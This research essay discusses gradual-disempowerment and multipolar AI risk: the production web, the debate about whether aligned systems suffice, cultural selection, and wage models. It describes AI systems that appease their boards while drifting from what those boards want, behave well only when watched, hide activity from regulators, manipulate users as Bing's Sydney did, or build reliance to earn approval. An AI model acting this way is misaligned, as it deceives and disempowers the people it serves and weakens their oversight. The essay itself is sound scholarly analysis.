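| **Single/multi** | She uses one system for fire safety, another for zoning and a third to schedule the work | Each does its own job, but together they may approve something that none of them has checked |
| **Multi/single** | The council, the builders and the neighbours all rely on one system | They want different things, and someone has to decide whose wishes count |
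| **Multi/multi** | Neighbouring cities and builders each have their own systems | Each system may serve its owner well, but the owners compete, and all of them may end up worse off |

For each kind of delegation, Critch and Krueger asked how people could understand, instruct and control the systems. Of their 29 research directions, which they did not rank, 12 concern one person with one system, and only four concern many people with many systems. Christiano's definition of intent alignment best fits the case of one person with one system, because many people may not share a single intention for a system to follow.

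Critch and Krueger also introduced the word "prepotent" for AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once deployed. They argued that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to threaten human survival. A network of fairly narrow systems that ran factories, mines and power stations might be prepotent if people could neither shut it down nor live without it. They listed economic displacement and "human enfeeblement" as hazardous social conditions, separately from the deployment of a misaligned prepotent system.

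### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, turned the multi/multi case into a story in which humanity dies out though no single person or machine is responsible. He acknowledged that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had described an earlier version of the idea in "Ascended Economy?" (2016), which imagines a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard what people value. Alexander wrote little about how the network would come to exist, which Critch tried to explain.

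The scenario starts with several ordinary technology companies selling software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that the software can run their teams directly, so firms in almost every industry automate layers of management, and sometimes the chief executive. One company then produces a version that can do software engineering, including upgrading the management software.

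Competition makes automation hard to refuse. Automated firms decide faster and negotiate better, and firms that keep people in charge fall behind. Automated firms also lose time whenever they deal with slower ones, so those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything.

Eventually these firms can supply one another with everything they need. The mine sells to the factory, the factory builds robots for the mine, and neither needs human workers or goods from firms outside the network. This closed loop is the production web. It still sells people many cheap goods, and the workers it replaces get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what it is doing because the firms have moved to digital currencies that leave no records regulators can use. Even the companies' boards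 can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. The firms are also hard to sue, because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

The harm comes last, when the firms no longer have any commercial reason to keep people alive. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but machines don't. By the time people agree that this is happening, they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them.

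Critch then changed the details. In one variant, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, until countries with looser rules attract the firms and the stricter countries relax theirs. The ending stays the same. Critch called this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. If one member wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to stop one person from eating there. Similarly, he thought, correcting or shutting down one company's AI might do little, and reducing competitive pressure on all the companies might work better.

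Critch and Russell (2023) included a revised version of the story in *TASRA*, which classifies risks to whole societies by who is accountable. The production web belongs to the first type, in which no single group is responsible for creating the technology. Their real-world example of this type is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage, but in the production web story the crash is slower and people can't reverse it.

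In the 2021 story, each firm aims roughly to maximise production. Critch and Russell instead gave their firms a mixture of aims, including profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. These firms are more believable because real companies behave somewhat like this. But the mixture also makes the cause of the disaster less clear, since software that copies an executive's ambition may not be doing what the company's owners want.

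The revised story ends with people having to decide when and how to shut the firms down by force. At best, they face decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. Critch and Russell compared this dependence to that of ants that live on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food, and so have to protect the trees. Christiano similarly said on AXRP that if people handed the economy to a system much more powerful than themselves, they could not undo it later, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose them, and most of that "everyone" would by then be AI systems.

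The story assumes that markets are highly efficient, but large companies can survive for decades despite being slower than their competitors, and customers sometimes refuse to buy from a firm they dislike. These factors might only slow the process down, but a delay of twenty years would give governments time to act. Critch and Russell suggested regulation like that of food and medicines, where an agency tests for harms that no individual would notice. However, food regulators rarely lose their powers because another country has looser rules, whereas the governments in Critch's story relax their rules for roughly that reason.

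### Whether aligned systems could form a production web

Critch's post led to a long public exchange about whether this could happen if every system were intent-aligned. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, both thought the systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary way.

Christiano asked when the firms stopped serving their shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate everything, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it would reinvest most of its earnings, but not why it would refuse to spend the proceeds as its owners wished. If people were running out of food and oxygen, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Long before that, an aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening and ask for help.

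Critch answered that owners who cared about people would lose out to those who cared only about acquiring more resources. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. He estimated that if most investors save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, her share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his case slightly stronger. In a very rich economy, 5% of income would be far more than people need to live on.

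Critch's best argument was about supervision. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law may forbid the boards from agreeing on it. The system has followed instructions throughout, and each instruction made sense given what the other boards were doing.

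Critch also thought that people should treat alignment as a matter of degree. A small shortfall in alignment could grow into a large one, just as 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is practically zero, while 1 stays 1. The comparison is alarming only if errors build up uncorrected. He considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system would tend to correct itself, but doubted that this would work over a wide range of starting points.

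Christiano replied that the chief executive in this story was a central example of misalignment. He said alignment research exists to prevent systems that keep their owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owners really want. It also exists to prevent systems that behave well only when people can check, while knowing that their actions will kill those people.

Christiano was right that a system that knows the air is running out and keeps quiet is not trying to do what the board wants. But Critch was right that the board would lose some control before any system did anything its owners would call disloyal. A board that cancels meetings to keep up with its rivals has given a real instruction, and a system that refused it would bankrupt the company without slowing anyone else down. If the systems were honest, Critch's ending would require many boards to keep giving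 such instructions after being told where this was leading.

Carl Shulman, who had earlier argued that obedient machines could help a government take over, thought governments would not let this happen. He expected aligned advisers to warn the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die with everyone else. Those few leaders could force companies to slow down, and they had already avoided nuclear war with one another. He thought America and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance that a single AI would take over the world.

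Another participant described a case in which no AI system is disloyal. Military leaders in two countries let AI systems decide how to threaten their enemies. The systems are trying to help but are bad at bargaining, so they recommend threats that trigger automatically and convince the leaders that this is safe. The two countries then destroy each other. These systems could be intent-aligned, because intent alignment only requires a system to try to help. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to be given such a role should be able to forecast the danger. He may be right, but leaders might still overestimate a system because it had done well at other tasks.

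Critch also suggested that the parts of rival societies devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves could. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones when they would do better by selling them. Critch said that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this is ordinary trade, and aligned firms could do the same. Critch did not explain what would give the less aligned firms an advantage.

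By the end, they disagreed less than they had seemed to at first. Shah wrote that the story needs failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and that it would stop being plausible if people greatly reduced either. Critch agreed. They still disagreed about what additional researchers should work on. Critch expected technology companies to put great effort into making AI do what they wanted, so he thought newcomers could add more by working on cooperation between companies and countries. Christiano thought the companies might well fail, and that it was easier to make progress on intent alignment.

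The exchange produced a plausible case of companies accepting less control than they wanted because their rivals had done so. Critch predicted that companies would deploy systems once the systems were reliable enough to give their owners an advantage, a lower standard than being safe for everyone when all companies use them. The exchange did not produce a convincing case of people dying out while every system remained fully intent-aligned, though later authors have returned to the question of whether alignment would be enough.

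### Selection and enfeeblement

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expected competition between companies and between armies to favour AI systems that replace people, deceive when it helps them, and gain power. He argued that natural selection needs only variation, some way of passing traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.

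Hendrycks's argument resembles Bostrom's argument about uploads, but it applies to software that companies buy. Buyers do much of the selecting, and they don't want software that deceives them. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and the dogs mostly get on with people. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where buyers can't see the trait, or where someone other than the buyer is harmed by it. For example, an army may want a system that deceives its enemies, and find out only later that the system deceives its own officers too. Hendrycks proposed designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation, so he did not think engineers could solve the problem alone.

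Most of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is about building machines that learn what people want and stay uncertain about it, so that they let people correct them. For simplicity, he modelled humanity and its machines as one human and one machine, a view that Critch and Russell later called insufficient. But he also warned that relying on machines could enfeeble people, even without competition or a faulty machine. Civilisation has lasted because each generation has had to learn what the previous one knew. Once machines can keep that knowledge and use it on people's behalf, people have much less reason to learn it, and after a few generations they may be unable to run their own society.

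Much of Russell's book proposes a technical solution to the control problem, but he thought the remedy here was cultural, because people would have to go on valuing competence and independence when they no longer needed them. He may have been too pessimistic, since people still study chess decades after computers began to beat the best players. However, people study chess because they enjoy it, and few would check structural drawings for that reason.

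## 2025: The gradual disempowerment argument

In January 2025, Kulveit and five colleagues combined dependence, competition and selection in a single argument. One of them, David Krueger, had earlier set out the four kinds of delegation with Critch. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's whimper, Christiano's two failures and the production web as earlier work. They mainly add an explanation of why institutions treat people as well as they do now, and so of what might change if that reason disappeared. A conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), followed in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

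### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well any system, whether software, a market or a government, gives people what they want. This is much broader than intent alignment. Their argument has five premises.

| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this | Empirical |
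| **2** | People keep these systems in line on purpose, for example by voting, and also because the systems need their labour and thinking | Empirical, about causes |
| **3** | If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want | Conditional forecast |
| **4** | Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Empirical about the rewards, a forecast about AI |
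| **5** | The systems affect one another, so a fault in one can make the others worse | Empirical |
| **6** | If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive, which would be an existential catastrophe | Conclusion: a conditional forecast and a value judgement |

The six claims don't include the prediction that AI will replace people. Kulveit and colleagues argue for that separately, mostly on the grounds that firms and states that keep people in a job will fall behind competitors that don't. Someone who expects AI mainly to help people do their existing jobs could therefore accept all six claims and still not expect disempowerment.

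The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues concede that governments have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. They answer that even these societies relied on people, and that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that could not support basic needs. But slave economies relied on the labour of slaves, and some lasted for centuries. Being needed protects people well only if they can withhold what others need from them. The safest version of the claim is that rulers who need workers have to at least keep enough of them alive.

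In the sixth claim, Kulveit and colleagues link disempowerment to existential catastrophe on the grounds that people with too little influence may be unable to feed or protect themselves. In discussing relative disempowerment, they also argue that an existential catastrophe would not require anyone to die. Even if life never became worse than it is today, they write, people would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends they choose, which would be an enormous loss of human potential.

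The survival version needs a further forecast about who gets land, energy and food. The other version, like Bostrom's definition of existential risk, depends on how much of humanity's potential is lost, in this case along with self-government. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment that arguments about power-seeking AI could involve, and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

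Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not give a probability. They quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He thought the loss of control would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die in the following decade. This is one researcher's estimate, and it is far higher than most of the argument's premises could support on their own.

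### Harms that build up until something breaks

A year earlier, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) had described a different slow route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She objects to the usual assumption that an AI catastrophe would be abrupt. She quotes Toby Ord, who writes about existential risk and holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She proposes instead the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society cannot recover.

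The disruptions Kasirzadeh describes are mostly harms that people already discuss as ethical or social problems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. One of her aims is to bring together two groups of researchers who often dismiss each other's concerns. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, had said that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious", but if Kasirzadeh is right, they could become so in combination.

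Both routes are gradual but otherwise quite different. Suppose permit offices everywhere used software that leaked applicants' data and let forged plans through, so that people stopped trusting official records. A cyberattack might then bring down a property market that would once have survived it. That would be a small version of what Kasirzadeh has in mind. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the offices could work better every year, and the market might never crash.

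The two routes also need different protections. Backups, reserves and secure software make a collapse less likely, but they don't give anyone a say in how society runs. If AI systems ran everything, making them more robust might even make the arrangement harder to change. And a society with a competent person in every post could still collapse after a large enough shock.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both routes in one category, "gradual loss of control". Its definition follows Kasirzadeh's build-up and trigger, but its worked example has no trigger: AI takes over jobs until people cannot afford to live. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki separate the routes. They split the probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that does not,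 and put gradual disempowerment without such a catastrophe in the second part. Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the chance of failing to recover from it leaves out the second part of the risk.

Kasirzadeh lists factors, such as historical precedents and expert opinion, for deciding when ordinary harms add up to an existential threat, but she sets no threshold. This makes her hypothesis hard to test before the collapse happens.

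### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument to the economy, culture and the state. They take culture, which earlier writers on AI had discussed least of the three, to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They treat it as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete, and those that spread and last well become common.

Some ideas, such as good recipes, spread because they help the people who use them, while others, such as chain letters, spread by exploiting people's fears. Both kinds need people to remember them, pass them on and act on them. This dependence limits the harm an idea can do, because a community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to lose out to other communities, and the idea declines with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have almost died out. The limit is weak, since many harmful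 ideas have lasted by offering their followers something in return, but in the long run it has ruled out the most destructive ones.

Earlier technologies changed how ideas travelled without removing this dependence. The printing press made copies, but people still wrote the books, read them and decided which to recommend. AI can take over each of these roles. It can write a song, recommend it to listeners and serve as an audience for other songs.

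Once AI systems do much of the choosing, ideas may spread because they are easy for machines to process and pass on, whether or not they are good for people. Kulveit and colleagues give one early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive and manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, would then take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The example is also mixed, because Sydney first became famous because it fascinated people.

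AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test variants of a message to see which one holds people's attention. With far more computing power, they could find psychological weaknesses faster, and political movements could refine extreme ideas faster. Societies have slowly learned to distrust spam and recognise online radicalisation, but they would have less time to develop new defences like these, which Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies". Faster cultural change could do harm even if people still made every choice themselves.

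They expect people to adopt AI in culture for understandable reasons. An AI companion has endless patience, and few friends do. As more conversation and entertainment runs through AI, avoiding it also becomes harder, until people can reach some parts of culture only through an AI system, much as they now need a lawyer to deal with the courts.

In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose influence within modern states is small. In the worse outcome, ideas hostile to people survive because machines keep spreading them, and individuals become a resource in cultural conflicts they don't understand.

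The worse outcome would require machines that can keep an idea going without human customers, and they would need money or other resources to do that. Even if AI does the writing and recommending, an idea that ruins people still loses its support as long as they are the audience and pay for what they consume. The extreme form of the claim about direction therefore depends on the economic part of the argument. The claim about speed is the more immediate worry because it does not depend on that part.

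People would also struggle to tell whether culture had gone wrong, because culture shapes what they want. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier societies. They think one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects people's welfare. But if AI had helped to form everyone's idea of welfare, a survey showing that people were content would be weak evidence that the culture was good for them.

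### Models as buyers

AI can change the direction of selection only if AI systems choose differently from people. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, tested whether language models do. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each of five models wrote its own description of every item, then chose between the human version and a model's version.

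The design resembles hiring discrimination experiments in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. In the preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked the model to recommend a product to a client or a paper for a literature review, so it was choosing between items, not judging prose. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

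The models mostly chose the items that models had described. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from 21,828 valid choices and found that, on average, the models picked the model-written version about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. The contrast with people was largest for products. When GPT-4 had written the description, the five models chose it between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

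Both texts described the same product, so choosing the model's version could not get the client a better product. With papers, however, human judges in the preprint also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues called their evidence of discrimination for papers inconclusive.

Żatuchin, who also works for the company Rankfor.AI, then tested whether each model favours its own writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which is consistent with no advantage. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of five points. The models therefore appear to share a preference for model-written text. For the cultural argument, this is more worrying than if each model favoured its own writing, because the models' effects would reinforce one another instead of partly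 cancelling out.

The study has several limits. In the preprint, the human judges were a small number of research assistants, not real shoppers. In the typical run for which Żatuchin could check, the order of the two texts decided the outcome for about 40% of the items. Newer models have replaced the five in the study and may choose differently. The experiment also covers only one round of choosing, whereas cultural evolution depends on the results of many rounds.

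A seller could avoid the bias by having a model write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues warn that paying for such a model could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market. The tax would probably be small, but if every seller paid it, human-written advertisements would disappear from that market even though no buyer had asked for this.

### Advice that people like

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in how people already use AI. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, whose chatbot they studied, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

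They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might tell her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or she might, for lack of time, have it write a public comment that misstates her view.

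Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated the potential for these three harms rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality was the most common, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which they treat as a risk factor for harm, not a harm in itself.

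These rates are low, but ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 80,000 conversations every week. The problem was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health. Some users asked for romantic messages 50 or 100 times in a conversation and apparently sent them word for word. The assistant also advised them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending the messages, and one said of a message that "it wasn't me".

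In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. Even one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

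The ratings matter more than the rates for the gradual disempowerment argument. Developers train their models on people's approval, so this is a present-day case of the fourth claim. The reward already favours something bad for people, and AI systems may learn to pursue it. The evidence is not conclusive. People may give a rating before they find out how a message was received, but some may really want to hand the decision over.

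Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

Their measure would miss much of what happens in the permit office. They count losing a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count for someone who has GPS. A reviewer who accepts sound recommendations and slowly forgets how to read a drawing could therefore seem fully empowered in every conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two levels, which they did not test. If teams of people and AI beat people working alone, but the teams' work expresses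 human values less well, the economy will contain more of that work over time.

A study of single transcripts also cannot follow how reliance grows. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University models this mathematically. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser. After each round,

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. For example, if η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts out ignoring the adviser follows it about 60% of the time after ten rounds and eventually about 83% of the time.

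In the main result, an adviser earns approval in each round and can give either the answer that earns the most now or one that builds reliance and earns more later. Building reliance earns more approval overall only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. The adviser's reward is the same in both cases, so a developer who tested only short sessions would not see the adviser build reliance.

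*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* also compares safeguards. An outside limit on how much the advice can influence a person's behaviour also limits how far her own power to get what she wants can shrink. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to make her rely on it. Neither safeguard restores power she has already lost.

Oberman calls his equation a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as well as changes in what people want, which are central to the cultural argument. The result also describes an adviser with a perfect strategy, and no one has shown that current chatbots plan this way. But the ratings Sharma and colleagues found show that the incentive he assumes is realistic.

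### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can carry harmful influence, in response to the objection that these systems keep one another in check. Governments do regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. But for decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway both laws and attitudes to smoking. If AI-run companies stopped serving people, they could use their wealth in the same way.

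They also argue that easing the problem in one system can make it worse in another. Suppose that AI does most of the work and the government taxes the profits to support everyone. People would have an income, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes, so power would shift from citizens to the government. If the government also regulated AI-made media, it would gain power over what people see and hear. Voters could demand more direct control of the government in return, but policy would then depend more on public opinion, which AI may be shaping.

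Each of these remedies works only while the system that provides it still serves people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that any of the three systems would do so for long, because all face the same incentives to replace people with something cheaper or faster.

This is a reason to be careful with remedies, but it does not show that they fail. Pensioners in many countries live largely on government payments, and politicians are still afraid to offend them because they have votes and the time to use them. But pensioners also have working relatives, which a whole population of pensioners would not have. The argument is strongest when every system weakens at about the same time. If one weakens much later than the others, people can use it to repair the rest.

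Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more broadly that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describes societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and act on it. If customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, it fails, whatever its finances were. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke movements, laws and conflicts that change its course before it arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

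Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice the change and coordinate to resist it, because companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping opinion and policy. This argument is most convincing late in the process. Early on, employers and governments still need people, so strikes and elections still work, but people have lost little and have less reason to resist. The outcome depends on whether enough people object while strikes and elections are still effective.

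Jedlička supports his case with historical analogies but does not estimate how strong the opposition would be. Opposition could also backfire, since a strike gives an employer an extra reason to automate the strikers' jobs. His criticism makes the forecast less certain but does not show that it errs in a particular direction.

### Whether people could recover

Kulveit and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people would be permanently disempowered, but none of their six claims mentions permanence. This is a gap, because a loss of influence that leaves people alive is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. A century without influence, followed by a recovery, would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

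In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the Sienickis treat permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The first condition in their definition of permanent disempowerment is that people have little influence, and the second is that they have no realistic way to regain it. Showing that people have little influence today establishes only the first. Showing that they have not regained it by a certain date does not establish the second, because they might regain it later.

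People can lose their influence over how their country is run and later regain it. In 1942 the Dutch had almost no say in how their country was run, but in 1946 they held a free general election, largely because foreign armies had driven out the German occupiers. If every country had lost its influence to AI systems, there would be nobody outside to help. This is one reason it matters that Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be global.

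*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the loss of human influence would last, mainly because a society that no longer depends on people would not fall for failing them, as past regimes eventually did when they failed people badly enough. The paper adds that the loss may disable the usual ways of correcting mistakes, and that people may not recognise the harm. These are good reasons to think recovery would be harder, but they remove only some of the ways back. Officials who still have formal authority might order the AI systems to train human replacements. Rival factions in a government might compete for popular support. The systems might also break down, leaving people to manage without them. An argument for permanence would have to explain why all such routes fail.

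Whether disempowerment is permanent depends on which routes back count as realistic, and so partly on what future people will be willing to sacrifice. Butler's Erewhonians reversed their dependence on machines, but only by giving up 271 years of invention. A modern country could in principle do the same with AI, but its government would probably refuse if that meant years of poverty that its rivals avoided. The Sienickis do not say how much hardship a route can involve before it stops being realistic. They also acknowledge that judging whether people have meaningful influence requires deciding whose influence matters and over which decisions.

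Unplugging the software for a while, as Winner suggested, could provide some evidence on this now. If a permit office ran this test every year and its staff worked more slowly or made more mistakes each time, going back to working without the software would be getting harder, even if the software had never made an error. Neither the study of Claude conversations nor the experiment with product descriptions measured anything like this.

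## The economic claim: wages, ownership and decisions

Economists have long measured how much of the economy depends on people, so the economic part of the argument is easier to test than the cultural part. Kulveit and colleagues start from the United States, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour about 60%. People influence what the economy produces both as workers, who can strike or refuse to join a company they think harmful, and as consumers, who decide what sells. Most people can spend only what they earn, so if AI did the work, companies would stop needing them as workers and they would have little money to spend as customers.

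### Pay and the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define it as the share of output paid as wages:

labour share = (average hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ total output

If an economy produces $100 of output per hour of human work and pays workers $60, the labour share is 60%. If AI then raises hourly output to $400 and pay rises to $120, the labour share falls to 30% even though workers earn twice as much. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives a formal example in which wages are high and the labour share is low.

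The labour share is a rough measure of how much of the economy runs on human work, and economists have decades of records of it. A falling share does not show that workers are getting poorer or that they have become dispensable. Electricians, for example, earn a tiny part of national income, but a city could not manage without them for long.

### How machines can raise wages and then cut them

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives the example of hammers and hands. Extra hammers are worth little without enough hands to use them, but they make each pair of hands worth more. Two things are substitutes if they can do the same job, so that more of one lowers the price of the other. Spreadsheets were substitutes for clerks who added up columns and complements to the accountants who used the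 totals.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), put both effects into one model. Its simplest version is

output = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents set how much each input matters. Because the inputs multiply, adding computers makes an hour of work more valuable. Hanson then let L include machines intelligent enough to replace a worker. As long as such machines cost more than the workers they would replace, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep building them until they earn no more than other computers do. Since people and these machines do the same work, people's wages then follow the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, so do wages.

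With numbers Hanson considered conservative, the economy's growth rate jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on while output doubles every 18 months. Hanson described two ways people might still do well. If customers value some services only when a human provides them, and this work keeps a constant share of output, wages again rise with the economy. And if people own a constant fraction of all capital, their incomes can rise quickly even though their wages don't.

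In Hanson's simplest version, machines become able to replace people in every job at once. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) instead divides work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing, so machines take over the easy ones first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task a person can.) In this model, early automation raises wages because it makes the economy more productive while the tasks left to people are still scarce. Past a certain point, there are more workers than those tasks need. Some workers have to do tasks that machines also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to what a machine would earn.

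This threshold can come well before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines start with about 61% of tasks. If nobody added capital, the threshold would come at about 82%, and wages would fall to just over a third of their starting level. New machines and buildings raise the threshold because they make workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, which Korinek and Suh simulated in four scenarios.

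| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and never all of them | They keep rising, as output grows by about 2% a year |
| **Baseline AGI** | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| **Aggressive AGI** | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
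| **Bout of automation** | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive. Their more useful result is that wages can keep rising right up until they collapse, so rising wages today are weak evidence about wages after much more automation.

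Even the first scenario holds only if nothing except labour is scarce. When Korinek and Suh added a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as minerals, and gave it 10% of output, wages peaked after about ten years and fell to the machine level after 25. But a society could decide to keep some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

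### Why the price of computing caps wages

Suppose a permit reviewer takes an hour to check a set of drawings, and software can do it equally well with $20 of computing. A city that can buy the software will not pay a person $40 to do the same work. If the price of computing halves every two years, the most the reviewer can charge for that hour falls to $10 after two years and about 60 cents after ten. She can avoid this by moving to work that AI does badly or expensively. If AI can do all work, her best option is whichever job takes AI the most computing to do.

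Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this idea general. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, a person's wage can be no higher than

A × (the computing needed to replicate the person's work)

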